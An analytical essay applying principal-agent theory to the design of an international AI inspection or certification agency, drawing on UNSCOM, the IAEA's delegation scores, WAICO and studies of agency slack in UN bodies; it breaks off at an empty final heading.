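# Principal-Agent Theory and the Design of an International AI Agency

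## What does the theory say about states and the organizations they create?

Principal-agent theory, which is used in economics and political science, studies what happens when one party, the principal, gives another, the agent, the authority to act for it, as when shareholders hire a manager or a legislature sets up a regulator. The agent usually knows things that the principal does not, and may want different things, so the principal has to decide how much freedom to allow and how much to spend on supervision. Political scientists have applied the theory to international organizations, where the member states are the principals and the organization, or its staff, is the agent. *Delegation under anarchy*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, is the standard statement of the theory in that field. It is the opening chapter of the 2006 book *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*.

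Anyone designing an international AI agency soon faces the theory's main problem, which is how much control member states should keep. If they can overrule the agency whenever its findings are inconvenient, outsiders have little reason to believe the findings, and the agency is close to useless. If they cannot, the staff may pursue a policy that no member asked for. Hawkins and colleagues start from the same two complaints about existing organizations. The people who protested against the World Trade Organization in Seattle in 1999 saw it and similar bodies as runaway bureaucracies. Other critics think these organizations are too obedient and serve as a respectable front for powerful Western countries. In their chapter, Hawkins and colleagues reply that organizations differ, and they set out to explain why states have built some to act independently, even to punish their own members, and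 have kept others under close control.

Two designs recur in proposals for AI. An inspection agency, or "IAEA for AI", would check compliance with agreed limits, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A scientific panel, or "IPCC for AI", would assess evidence for governments without regulating anything, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes a version of each: a commission to build expert consensus on the technology's opportunities and risks, and a governance organization to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance with them. The same year, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed existing proposals and sorted them into seven models, including scientific consensus-building and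 the enforcement of restrictions. Few scholars have explicitly applied principal-agent theory to such bodies, so most of its implications for them are extrapolated from older organizations.

### The vocabulary

Hawkins and colleagues define delegation as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, that lets an agent act for a principal and that the principal can revoke. Delegation always involves a contract, though it may be unwritten. An actor counts as a principal only if it can both grant the authority and revoke it. The US Congress can remove a president by impeachment, but this power alone does not make Congress the president's principal. If Congress authorizes the president to design environmental regulations, and can withdraw that authority when it dislikes the results, then it is the principal for that task. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*,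 insists that revocability also separates delegation from abdication, since an owner who has given up every right over a thing no longer has an agent.

Some economists use "principal" more loosely, for anyone who can affect the agent's incentives. Campaign donors would then be principals of legislators, and a large AI company would be a principal of any agency it lobbied. Hawkins and colleagues reject this usage because almost any strategic interaction would fit it. They call such actors third parties, and expect them to try hard to influence the agent, either directly or by lobbying its principals. AI companies fit this label well because they could not dismiss an agency's director, although they hold much of the technical knowledge the agency would need.

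Agency slack occurs when an agent acts independently in ways the principal does not want. It takes two main forms. The first is shirking, which means doing too little work, as when an AI inspector skips half the scheduled visits to data centers. The second is slippage, a shift of policy away from what the principal wants and towards what the agent wants. For example, inspectors might work hard but spend their time on uses of AI that they think matter more than the ones the members asked them to examine. Slippage that builds up over the years is called drift.

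Two further terms, discretion and autonomy, are easy to confuse. Discretion is leeway that the principal writes into the contract by fixing the goal and leaving the means to the agent. A commander who orders a lieutenant to take a hill grants more discretion than one who orders a frontal assault at noon. Autonomy is the range of independent action still open to the agent once all the principal's controls are in place, and it is a by-product of imperfect control. Büthe, in a review of *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, describes discretion as the inverse of the precision of the rules. He also limits autonomy to action against the principal's interests. The book's own account is better, because Hawkins and colleagues say that an agent can use its autonomy to help the principal as well as to undermine it.

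Agency loss is the harm from slack plus whatever the principal spends on contracting, monitoring and control. It is never zero, since even a perfectly loyal agent needs a contract and some supervision. States considering delegation must weigh the expected loss against the expected benefits.

### The weapons inspectors in Iraq

Hawkins and colleagues cite the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq as an example of an agent with a great deal of discretion but little autonomy. The inspectors could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but on this account, the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results.

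The example illustrates the concept, but it probably overstates how far the pressure worked. Tierney, who co-wrote the chapter, returned to the case two years later and reached a rather different view. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA the job of verifying Iraq's nuclear disarmament and created a new body, UNSCOM, to do the same for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. UNSCOM then set up its own intelligence-analysis unit over US objections. In 1995, over Russian objections, it set up another unit to uncover Iraqi concealment. When Russia and France complained in 1998 that the inspectors were too aggressive, UNSCOM carried on as before. In 2002 and 2003, Washington badly wanted a report that would help it win votes for war, but it could do very little to shape what the inspectors wrote.

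Tierney's explanation is that the principal was the Security Council as a whole, not any single state. The Council was a collective principal, meaning several states that must agree among themselves before they can instruct the agent under one contract. A new instruction needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. After 1995 the five rarely agreed, so the inspectors could rely on their existing mandate for protection. This reading also fits the 2006 definitions better than the 2006 example does, because autonomy is what remains after the principal's controls, and a complaint from one Council member is not a control.

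The Council did eventually tighten its control. By 1999 credible evidence had emerged that the United States had sent intelligence officers into Iraq with UNSCOM's teams, where they planted listening devices. The Council dissolved UNSCOM and replaced it with UNMOVIC. Standard UN staffing rules now applied, diplomats joined the inspection teams, a college of twenty commissioners oversaw the work, and the chairman had to report every three months. Tierney concedes that the spying shows the limit of analyzing only formal lines of authority, since the United States got what it wanted from the agent with no right to instruct it.

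The case suggests that the voting rule for changing an AI agency's instructions matters about as much as the text of its mandate. If rival powers each held a veto over changes to those instructions, they would find it hard to redirect the inspectors once work had begun, even if one of them disliked the reports.

### Why states delegate, and how they keep control

In principal-agent theory, states have four main reasons to delegate. The first is expertise, because few governments could evaluate an advanced AI model on their own, and one specialist staff costs less than many. The second is that an agent can make collective decisions easier, for instance by drafting the proposal that members vote on. The third is that an agent can settle disputes. *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos 2008) finds that almost half of the international agreements in its dataset delegate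 something, most often dispute resolution. The fourth is to make commitments credible. In 1991 Iraq would not admit American troops to check its disarmament, and the United States would not accept a permanent ceasefire on Iraq's word alone, so both accepted UN inspectors.

These reasons call for different amounts of independence. A state that wants expertise needs a competent agent and may be happy with an obedient one, while a state that wants others to believe its promises needs an agent it cannot pressure. Alter, in *Delegation to international courts and the limits of recontracting political power*, treats international courts as an example of the second kind. Principal-agent theory expects them to be among the more independent agents, by design. By the same logic, an AI inspection agency meant to reassure rivals about each other would need more independence from its members than one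 that only gives them technical help.

Against the benefits stand five means of control, which Hawkins and Jacoby (2006), in *How agents matter*, list as detailed rules, screening and selection, monitoring and reporting requirements, institutional checks, and sanctions. In an AI inspection agency they might look like this:

- Detailed rules narrow the agent's discretion before it starts work. The treaty could name the amount of computing power above which inspectors must examine a training run, instead of telling them to look for "dangerous" systems.
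- Screening and selection settle who the agent will be. Members could refuse to appoint any inspector who owns shares in an AI developer.
- Monitoring and reporting tell the principals what the agent has been doing. Da Conceição-Heldt, Isidro and Knecht include under this heading both "police patrols", in which principals go and look for themselves, and "fire alarms", in which they wait for others to complain. A fire alarm for AI might be an office where a company could report an inspector who copied more than the mandate allows.
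- Institutional checks give a second body a say. The director might need the consent of a separate technical board before declaring a state in breach.
- Sanctions, in this theory, fall on the agent and not on the states it inspects. Members could cut the agency's budget or decline to renew the director's term.

Each of these controls has drawbacks besides its financial cost. A precise rule about computing power can become outdated if the treaty isn't amended. A threat to cut the agency's budget that is strong enough to stop a wayward inspector can also stop an honest one, so an agency under that threat doesn't have much credibility. How well such controls have worked in practice is a separate and partly empirical question.

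### Delegation is not pooling

States can also give up control without creating an agent. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks 2014) treats an organization's authority as having two independent dimensions. One is delegation to an international agent, such as the UN Secretariat. The other is pooling, in which the states themselves decide jointly, for example by majority vote, as they do in the UN General Assembly. States delegate to reduce the difficulty of working together, which is greater in organizations with more members and a broader scope. Pooling depends on whether each state is willing to give up its national veto.

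Within one organization, a state can delegate authority over one question without pooling its sovereignty on another. As Tierney points out, the United States has delegated authority over how aid is allocated to the World Bank. But a change to the Bank's basic rules takes 85 percent of the votes, and the United States holds more than 15 percent, so it can block any such change and has not pooled its sovereignty on that question. Voting rules also determine who the collective principal is. A military commander who answers to NATO's council can get new orders only if every member agrees, while a simple majority is enough in the assembly of the World Health Organization.

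An AI agency could likewise score high on delegation and low on pooling, or the reverse. If its inspectors chose their own sites and published their findings, but reported to a council where every member could veto any response, states would have delegated a lot and pooled hardly anything. A council that could ban a type of AI system by majority vote, but had no staff to check compliance, would involve much more pooling than delegation. "Strong" and "weak" describe neither arrangement well. Inspection can be split in a similar way, into monitoring and enforcement. Bradley and Kelley (2008) put both in one category of their typology of delegated authority, but Tierney objects that in Iraq the inspectors only monitored, while enforcement stayed with the states.

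### A thin view of agents

So far the agent has been little more than someone who may misbehave and whom principals must therefore watch. Contributors to the 2006 volume, as well as outside critics, have complained about this. Hawkins and Jacoby write that the literature has "a remarkably thin view of agent behavior". Its classic description of agents, as "self-interest seeking with guile", was already almost twenty years old, and most later work had added little. Scholars had catalogued what principals do to control agents but had paid much less attention to what agents do in return. Hawkins and Jacoby add that some of these agent strategies are not very hidden at all. UNSCOM's intelligence unit seems to be a good example, because the inspectors interpreted their mandate broadly in full view of a Council that could not agree to stop them.

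In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, Barnett and Finnemore (1999) blame economic theories of organization for the neglect of what international organizations do after states create them. Their alternative starts from Max Weber's sociology of bureaucracy. On this view, an organization has power because it is a bureaucracy, with expertise and rules that others accept as authoritative, and its internal culture shapes what its staff see as a problem. In *Rules for the World* (2004), they argue that bureaucracies can become obsessed with their own rules. Applied to AI, this suggests that inspectors who are neither lazy nor deceitful might still come to treat a completed checklist as if it were safety, and keep filling it in after changes in the technology had made it outdated. Threatening their budget would not obviously help, and might make them follow the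 checklist more rigidly.

Defenders of the theory reply that it does not specify what agents want. Hawkins and colleagues say that each specific theory "fills in" the preferences of principals and agents, who may be altruistic or selfish, well informed or not. Inspectors devoted to their checklist are then agents with a certain kind of preference. Pollack (2007), in *Principal-Agent Analysis and International Delegation*, similarly sets aside one group of critiques as "red herrings" that misstate what scholars in the field argue. He treats separately the charge that the approach fails to predict when principals delegate and when agents become influential.

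The reply is correct, but it leaves the theory with much less predictive power. Suppose an AI inspection agency reports no violations for five years. The inspectors may be shirking, they may sympathize with the companies, their checklist may be unable to detect the violations that matter, or there may have been no violations. If the analyst can choose the agent's preferences after seeing the result, the framework fits all of these explanations, and it would have fitted a large number of violation reports just as well. To make a real prediction, someone has to find out beforehand, using evidence from outside the framework, what the inspectors want and how they think. Gailmard (2013), in *Principal Agent Models of Legal Institutions*, describes the theory as a family of models rather than one overarching theory, and a family of models can fit many different outcomes.

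Tierney would recover some precision by restricting the model to formal rules. These are written down in advance, so an analyst cannot adjust them to suit the outcome, and in Iraq they explained why individual members failed to redirect the inspectors. He warns against stretching the model to include social norms or the influence of third parties, but accepts that models built on formal rules will predict badly if an organization's staff respond mainly to bribes, narrow interest groups or large commercial banks. This is a serious concern for any AI agency that depends on industry for information and recruits, because AI companies could influence its staff in the same way as the banks.

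Later research has tried to measure informal influence directly. *Means of bureaucratic influence* (2024) treats an organization's formal autonomy and its informal administrative style as separate sources of influence. Anyone designing an AI agency would likewise have to consider where the inspectors will come from as well as what the treaty allows them to do. An agency run by former nuclear inspectors could operate quite differently from one run by former AI-company engineers, even under identical controls.

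## Would states delegate authority over AI, and could they keep control of the agency?

Controls on an AI agency matter only if states create one. Hawkins and colleagues predict that, for the same benefits, states are less likely to delegate the more their preferences diverge and the more an organization's voting rules differ from the real distribution of power among its members.

Diverging preferences matter because states must agree on an instruction before giving it to an agent, and each must consider that the agent may follow a rival's interpretation of it. Voting rules also matter because powerful states can often get much of what they want alone, so they give something up by joining a body in which weaker states can outvote them.

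Neither condition was favorable to a global AI agency in 2026. At the United Nations in September, the United States rejected a global governance structure for AI. But two months later, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). In July he had told an audience in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A seat need not mean an equal vote, but if it did, the voting rule would poorly reflect the distribution of power in AI, since American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the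 most capable models.

Meanwhile, the United States and China have started to cooperate on AI directly, without delegating authority to an agency. After a summit in September, Washington announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). This is roughly what principal-agent theory would predict for rivals that share a few interests. Each government keeps full control of its own conduct, but neither gets an independent inspector to verify the other's claims.

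States might still delegate. The predictions assume that the benefits of delegation stay fixed, so a serious AI accident could make states more willing to delegate even if their preferences remained just as far apart. Preferences also vary by task. A government that refuses to let an international body govern AI in general might still want inspectors to confirm that a rival is observing a particular limit. The agreement also doesn't have to last. In Iraq, the inspectors' mandate outlived the consensus behind it. Similarly, a brief agreement between the United States and China might be enough to start an AI agency, and their later disputes would make its authority hard to revoke. Both governments can foresee this, which gives them a reason to hesitate.

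### The organization in Shanghai

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) seems at first to contradict the prediction about voting rules. China, one of the two leading powers in AI, proposed and hosts an organization in which other members can outvote it.

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in July 2026. By August it had 37 members: sixteen in Asia (including Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia), according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The United States, India, Japan and all European Union members are absent from the list. In November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman referred to 38 founding members and said China had been the first to ratify the agreement, according to Yicai's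 *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

The legal scholar Magliveras (2026) has analyzed the agreement article by article. It creates only two organs, a Secretariat and a Council of member states, which makes the decisions. Two-thirds of all members make a quorum. The Council decides by consensus or, if every effort at consensus fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Each member has one vote, so China's would count the same as Lesotho's. If all 38 founding members ratified, 26 would make a quorum, and if only those 26 voted, 18 votes, fewer than half of the membership, would carry a decision.

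However, not much depends on these votes. WAICO's functions are to match supply and demand for civilian AI among its members, help them build capacity, coordinate their strategies and technical standards, and encourage open-source development. None of the functions that Magliveras lists involves inspecting or penalizing anyone. In Hooghe and Marks's terms, the members have pooled some authority but delegated hardly any, and a powerful state risks little by losing a vote about training programs. The members also chose to join, so the governments that disagree most with China are not there to outvote it. Formal votes may not even reflect who has influence. SESEC leaves open whether the organization will be truly pluralist or whether its members will in practice adopt Chinese-led standards.

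WAICO is therefore compatible with both predictions, but only because they concern delegation and states have delegated very little to it. It would be a better test if the Council tried to adopt legally binding rules, a possibility that Magliveras raises, because China would then have to decide whether to let a majority of other governments bind it.

The agreement is also unusual in entering into force after only three ratifications. With three members, two would make a quorum, so two governments could adopt the financial regulations and rules of procedure for an organization that 38 states helped to found. Magliveras worries that such a body would in effect be a bilateral arrangement. The founders of an AI inspection agency would have good reason to require more ratifications, because the first members would also choose the first director.

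### What makes an agency slip out of control

If states did create an agency with real powers, some designs would be easier to control than others. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022) compared sixteen UN institutions to find which features are associated with slack.

Slack is hard to observe, so the study inferred it from four possible reactions by member states: hiring an outside body to evaluate the organization, setting up a committee to monitor it, cutting its budget, and reducing its staff. An organization scored 1 for at least three reactions, 0.7 for two, 0.3 for one, and 0 for none, and a reaction that the evidence stressed heavily could count double. The evidence came from 23 reports by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, an external oversight body. The UN Conference on Trade and Development scored 1. The inspectors had found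 "organizational malaise" there, and its extra-budgetary contributions had fallen from $36.8 million in 2007 to $30.7 million in 2010. The International Civil Aviation Organization, whose member states take part in its daily management, scored 0.

Heldt and colleagues then scored four features of each organization:

- Staffing rules favor the agent if, for example, the secretariat recruits competitively and extends contracts on its own authority. They favor the member states if governments vet recruits or pay for posts with earmarked money.
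- Permeability is the access that outsiders such as companies, unions and charities have to the organization, and the part they play in its decisions.
- The mandate may be precise or vague.
- Delegation here means something narrower than usual, namely how far authority is spread among departments below the director. A director with many semi-independent departments can blame them when something goes wrong.

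Their method, qualitative comparative analysis, treats each organization as a combination of features and identifies combinations that nearly always occur with the outcome. It does not estimate each feature's average effect, and it allows different combinations to lead to the same outcome.

Two combinations of features led to slack, and both included staffing rules that favor the agent. The first combined these rules with wide access for outsiders, as at the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Labour Organization (ILO) and UNESCO. The second combined them with extensive internal delegation and a vague mandate, as at the World Intellectual Property Organization and also UNESCO. Together, they account for nine of the eleven cases of slack.

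Staffing rules appear in both combinations and account for most of the result. This is clearer when the cases are sorted by staffing and access alone. There are seventeen cases because Heldt and colleagues scored the World Tourism Organization twice, before and after a reorganization.

| Staffing rules favor | Outsiders' access | Cases | Cases with slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organization | Wide | 7 | 7 |
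| The organization | Narrow | 4 | 3 |
| Member states | Wide | 4 | 1 |
| Member states | Narrow | 2 | 0 |

Ten of the eleven organizations that controlled their own staffing showed slack, compared with one of the six where member states controlled it. Among organizations with similar staffing rules, wide access for outsiders makes much less difference. The World Tourism Organization comes closest to a natural experiment. After its reorganization, staffing rules favored the member states and its slack score fell from 1 to 0.3, although outsiders had as much access as before and the mandate was just as vague. However, seventeen cases are very few, and other things also changed at the World Tourism Organization.

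The Food and Agriculture Organization was an exception because it controlled its own staffing but showed little slack. Its mandate was narrow, and it relied heavily on temporary workers, issuing 6,477 short-term and non-staff contracts in a single year. Heldt and colleagues suggest that people who leave so soon don't absorb the organization's outlook. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime was also an exception. Governments controlled its staffing through earmarked money, yet slack occurred. Only a few donors had this control, and an incomplete merger of two older bodies had left many functions duplicated.

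The weakest part of the study is its measure of slack, which is based on budget cuts. An agent that hides its slack well goes unpunished and scores 0, while an organization that loses money for unrelated reasons scores too high. Heldt and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but their example of UNESCO shows a third. UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011 with the support of Russia and of African and Arab states. The US government regarded this as slippage by the secretariat and withheld its contributions. But if other members supported the decision, it looks more like a quarrel among the principals than an agent defying its collective principal, and budget cuts can't be used to distinguish the two. An AI agency that depended on American and Chinese money would probably see many quarrels of this kind.

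The IAEA scored low on all four features and showed only one of the four reactions, a budget cut. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to model an AI agency on it, although no other organization had that combination of scores.

### Getting control back

States can sometimes rein in an agent after slack has occurred. Their chances seem to depend on central monitoring, how fragmented the organization is, and whether their threats are credible.

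In 2015 the European Commission was helping to supervise the emergency loans to Greece. Its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, began discussing bridge financing with the Greek prime minister, although the eurozone governments opposed it. Germany, backed by the Netherlands and Finland, complained that the Commission had overstepped its mandate, and the German finance minister proposed taking away some of its powers. The governments soon regained control because Commission officials already reported regularly to committees of finance ministers, so the ministers knew what was happening and could carry out their threat.

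The WHO was much harder to control. From the 1980s onwards its member states cut the regular budget, moved money into earmarked funds and kept adding oversight bodies. But most of the monitoring reached only the headquarters in Geneva, not the six regional offices and more than 150 country offices. When the African regional office refused to give information to the external auditor, the auditor resigned. Budget cuts also became much less effective as other donors contributed more. In 2014 the Gates Foundation gave $256 million, close to the $300 million from the United States.

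The two bodies differ in monitoring, structure and funding, so the comparison cannot show which of these matters most. But it suggests that states would find it easier to correct a single AI inspectorate that reports to a standing committee than a network of regional AI centers with their own donors.

### AI companies as third parties

An AI agency could hardly avoid working closely with AI companies, which own the models it would examine, employ many of the people qualified to examine them, and hold most of the data on how the models behave. The companies would still be third parties rather than principals, because they could not revoke the agency's authority, even if they could ruin an evaluation by refusing to cooperate.

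Different rules could turn AI developers into principals. At the ILO, representatives of employers and workers vote alongside governments on the budget and the choice of director-general, so Heldt and colleagues count them as principals. If an AI agency gave developers the same rights, the companies it inspects would help choose its head.

Denying companies a vote would probably not be enough to prevent slack. Seven cases combined agent-friendly staffing with wide access for outsiders. In five of them, outsiders had little or no formal power, but slack still occurred. Of the four organizations that combined wide access with state control over staffing, three showed little or no slack. Heldt and colleagues did not study AI bodies, but if the same pattern holds for them, the founders of an AI agency should worry about recruitment first.

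Besides a ban on owning shares in AI developers, an obvious rule would forbid developers to lend employees to the agency. Contract length is a harder question. Short contracts may have helped to limit slack at the Food and Agriculture Organization, but an AI inspector with a two-year contract would soon need another job, most likely at one of the companies under inspection. A long, non-renewable term followed by a ban on working for developers seems safer, though it would put off some good candidates. State control over appointments, such as letting Washington and Beijing each veto individual inspectors, might also reduce slack, but it would give third countries less reason to trust the agency.

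WAICO's funding rules are permissive. Besides members' dues, it may accept money from corporations and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organization's purposes. It may also earn revenue from cooperative projects. Outside money matters less for a body that organizes training than it would for one that inspects its donors. An inspection agency could instead charge developers a compulsory fee at a rate set by the member states, so that no company could threaten to stop paying. The WHO's experience suggests that voluntary gifts also weaken member states' power over the budget, which is a further reason to refuse them.

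Access is the one area where more openness might help. Heldt and colleagues concede that the more outsiders can observe an agent, the more likely its principals are to hear about bad behavior. An agency that met only developers would hear only their side, but if it also met academics, rival companies and civil society groups, more people would be watching it. Publishing a record of all these meetings would cost very little.

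Companies may also influence an agency before it exists, by lobbying governments over its design. In *The Institutional Design of International Organizations in the Global Governance of AI*, Johannes Geith, a political scientist at Stockholm University, argues that technical expertise gives firms considerable influence over the design of such organizations, and proposes that elites, firms and citizens want different things from them. The abstract describes a new dataset and a plan to analyze texts for these preferences, but gives no results.

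### What tight control costs

All of these rules are meant to reduce slack, but reducing slack doesn't necessarily make an agency good at its job. Dan Honig, in *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (2019), compared the success ratings of more than 14,000 aid projects run by nine development agencies. Agencies under tight political constraint constantly had to justify themselves to politicians, so they tended to manage projects by targets that were easy to report. Others left more to the judgment of their field staff. Honig found that political constraint did more damage to performance in unpredictable settings, such as fragile states. Field staff are usually the first to notice that a plan no longer fits the situation, but they can't do much about it if every change needs approval from headquarters.

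There is a good case for applying this to AI, because the technology can change between a treaty body's meetings. An evaluator who discovers that a standard test no longer detects a dangerous ability should not have to wait for a council of rival governments to approve a new test. Heldt and colleagues also accept that going beyond instructions can be useful, and cite the European Central Bank's role in the euro crisis.

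The analogy with aid is weaker for inspections than for technical advice. People who receive aid generally want the project to work, while a developer under inspection may prefer that the inspector find nothing. An inspector who has the freedom to improve a test can also use that freedom to go easy on a developer. The results are also harder to judge. An evaluator can visit a finished clinic, but a report of no violations could mean either that the developer complied or that the inspector missed something.

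The right amount of control therefore probably depends on the task. Counting the chips in a data center is fairly predictable, so members could set detailed rules for it without losing much. Judging what a new model can do is closer to Honig's unpredictable settings, so members could let evaluators change their methods immediately, as long as they explain each change to a technical committee afterwards.

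## How much authority and independence would an inspection agency need?

The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, started with much less authority than it has now. R. L. Brown's delegation index, published in 2010, measures the change. Brown scores an organization on ten indicators and adds up the points. Four indicators cover the services it provides to members, which are helping to write the rules, monitoring, judging compliance, and enforcement. Two cover its staff and budget. The other four cover its autonomy in staffing, finance and management, and how firmly membership binds the states.

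Three of the scales matter most for an inspectorate:

- Monitoring runs from 0 to 7. An agency earns one point each for choosing the time of routine inspections, choosing the place, deciding how intrusive they are, and producing new data by analyzing what it collects. Special investigations add one point if only a member state can start them, two if the agency can start them without approval, and three if an outsider can.
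- Compliance runs from 0 to 3, with one point for the authority to judge whether a state has complied, one for using evidence from outside the agency's own inspections, and one for being allowed to keep some evidence from the members.
- Enforcement runs from 0 to 5. An agency that can deny the benefits of membership scores 2, one that can propose specific sanctions scores 3, one that can impose compulsory sanctions scores 4, and one that can coerce states by itself scores 5. Brown skips 1 to give enforcement more weight.

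### How the IAEA gained authority

The IAEA's total was 15.82 in 1958 and 19.56 in 1970, and it averaged 27.60 from 1998 to 2007.

In the early years, governments approved each inspector who entered their territory, learned the details of visits in advance and restricted the inspectors' movements. Brown gives the agency a monitoring score of 1 for this period. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, required its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The agency could now choose when to inspect and could demand special inspections in addition to routine ones, so Brown raises its score to 3.

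The IAEA's next big increase in authority followed the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had been running an entire covert nuclear program alongside its declared one, which the agency had not detected. Routine inspections covered predetermined points, so a state could pass them all while building something elsewhere. The Board of Governors, the member states that oversee the agency, responded by expanding environmental sampling and unannounced visits, and by letting the staff use intelligence from governments and public sources. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary further agreement, gave inspectors access at short notice and information about a country's whole nuclear fuel cycle. By 1998 the agency scored 5 of 7 for monitoring and 3 of 3 for compliance.

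States gave the IAEA no new powers to punish, so its enforcement score stayed at 2 of 5 throughout. The agency can suspend a member's privileges and stop its assistance, but for anything stronger it has to report the case to the UN and rely on governments to act. Its total score has risen by almost twelve points since 1958. New monitoring powers account for four of those points, a larger role in drafting the rules for three, and growth in staff and budget for about three.

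Brown also tested two explanations for this growth. The agency's authority tended to be greater when the United States was relatively weaker, which does not fit the view that powerful states build such bodies to serve themselves. The number of countries with nuclear weapons or weapons programs did not explain the growth either. Neither result is strong, because the data cover only one agency over about fifty years.

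### The Board

States kept control mainly through the Board, which approves safeguards agreements, appoints inspectors and decides, based on staff reports, whether a country has broken its obligations. The Board usually decides by consensus, although the agency's statute allows a simple majority on most questions. The staff have more freedom over recruitment. In the mid-1990s governments lost their veto over the hiring of their own nationals, which raised the staffing score from 2.5 to the maximum of 3.

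In 1972 the Board grew from 23 seats to 34 so that the states facing most of the new NPT inspections would have more control over the staff. Brown's score for management autonomy fell accordingly, from 0.843 to 0.777, but this indicator has two problems.

Brown's scores appear to use different voting rules in different years. Each score is one minus the smallest share of the membership that can push a change through the Board. The 1958 value fits a simple majority, since 12 of the 23 governors could do it in an agency of 66 members, and 1 − 12/66 = 0.818. The 2005 value fits a two-thirds majority, since 24 of the 35 governors could do it in an agency of 139 members, and 1 − 24/139 = 0.827. A simple majority would have given 0.871. The values for the early 1970s also fit two-thirds. If Brown had used two-thirds throughout, the 1958 score would have been 0.758, and the long-run rise in autonomy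 would have been larger than the published figures suggest. The fall in 1972 appears under either rule, and the effect on the agency's total is tiny.

The other, more serious problem is that the score falls when more states have to agree, yet in Iraq the inspectors were freest when their principals could not agree on new instructions. Brown's number seems to measure the Board's independence from the wider membership, rather than the staff's independence from the Board. The enlarged Board represented the inspected states better, but it may have found it harder to redirect the inspectors.

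Brown concedes that some of the measures may look ad hoc and that the weights are debatable. The roughly equal weights for services and autonomy are a first estimate, because no data existed from which to derive better ones. The index also ignores differences among the principals, so an agency run by close allies could get the same score as one run by rivals. There is also an arithmetic discrepancy, since the component scores that Brown describes for 1958 add up to 16.82, one point more than the published total.

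The separate scales are therefore more useful than the total. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), for example, scores 4 for monitoring, 2 for compliance and 5 for enforcement. On Brown's reading, it can decree an embargo on chemical trade with a member, but it cannot formally judge that the member has broken the treaty. The IAEA has nearly the opposite combination of scores.

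### Two designs for an AI agency

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* distinguishes organizations that check whether countries regulate an industry properly from more intrusive ones that would inspect large data centers themselves. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the less intrusive kind, an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. It would check that a country had adopted minimum safety standards and could enforce them, while national regulators dealt with the developers. It is modeled on the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force, which evaluates countries' controls on money laundering.

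Brown's scales can show how much the two designs differ. The scores below for the AI bodies are illustrative and depend on assumptions that neither Brown nor Trager and colleagues make.

| Scale (maximum) | IAEA from 1998 | AI agency that inspects directly | AI agency that certifies regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (7) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Compliance (3) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Enforcement (5) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
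| Staffing (3) | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Sum (18) | 13 | 12.5 | 7 |

The direct inspectorate chooses when and where to inspect, analyzes its findings and can open a special investigation without anyone's approval, but the treaty sets how intrusive its inspections may be. It can judge compliance, use tips from whistleblowers and withhold trade secrets from its members. It recruits its own staff, but members can vote to reject a candidate, and this lowers its score by half a point.

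The certifier audits regulators on agreed dates. It gets one monitoring point for its analysis and another because a member can request an extra audit. It judges compliance and accepts outside evidence, but shares all its evidence with the members. It borrows its auditors from national regulators, so it scores only 1 for staffing. With its own permanent staff, it could score 3 there and 9 overall.

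Both bodies score 2 for enforcement, since each can withhold a benefit, but the certifier's decisions could have much larger effects. In aviation, the US regulator can ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's safety oversight falls below the international standard. Trager and colleagues want governments to place similar restrictions on trade in AI products and chips with uncertified jurisdictions. They suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that stopped enforcing them would risk losing its own certificate. Enforcement normally requires states to act together, but under this arrangement it would happen unless they acted together to avoid it. This could work well against a small country. It is harder to imagine most governments cutting themselves off from American or Chinese AI because an auditor had found fault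 with that country's regulator.

The certifier also depends on a longer chain of delegation, because governments delegate auditing to the international body and each government separately delegates regulation to its own agency. The main advantage is that this protects secrets by keeping foreign inspectors out of the laboratories. Trager and colleagues worry that states with less advanced AI industries would use an international body to learn technological secrets, as some are thought to have done through the IAEA. National regulators can also respond to a violation faster than an international organization can.

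The certifier mainly loses information, because it sees a regulator's account of a data center rather than the data center itself. If the regulator goes easy on a national champion, it may be doing exactly what its government wants. In that case there is no agency slack from the government's point of view, and the certifier has to detect cooperation between the regulator and its government.

Political scientists use the term orchestration for a still looser arrangement, in which an organization enlists willing intermediaries by offering them information, money or recognition, without hard control over them. An AI body could give national AI safety institutes a common set of tests and publicize the results. Certification is similar in that the international body neither grants a regulator's authority nor can revoke it. But a certifier can threaten to withdraw something valuable, while an orchestrator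 can do little if an institute loses interest. Orchestration would therefore suit the early work of developing tests better than catching a government that cheats.

### Who would govern the agency?

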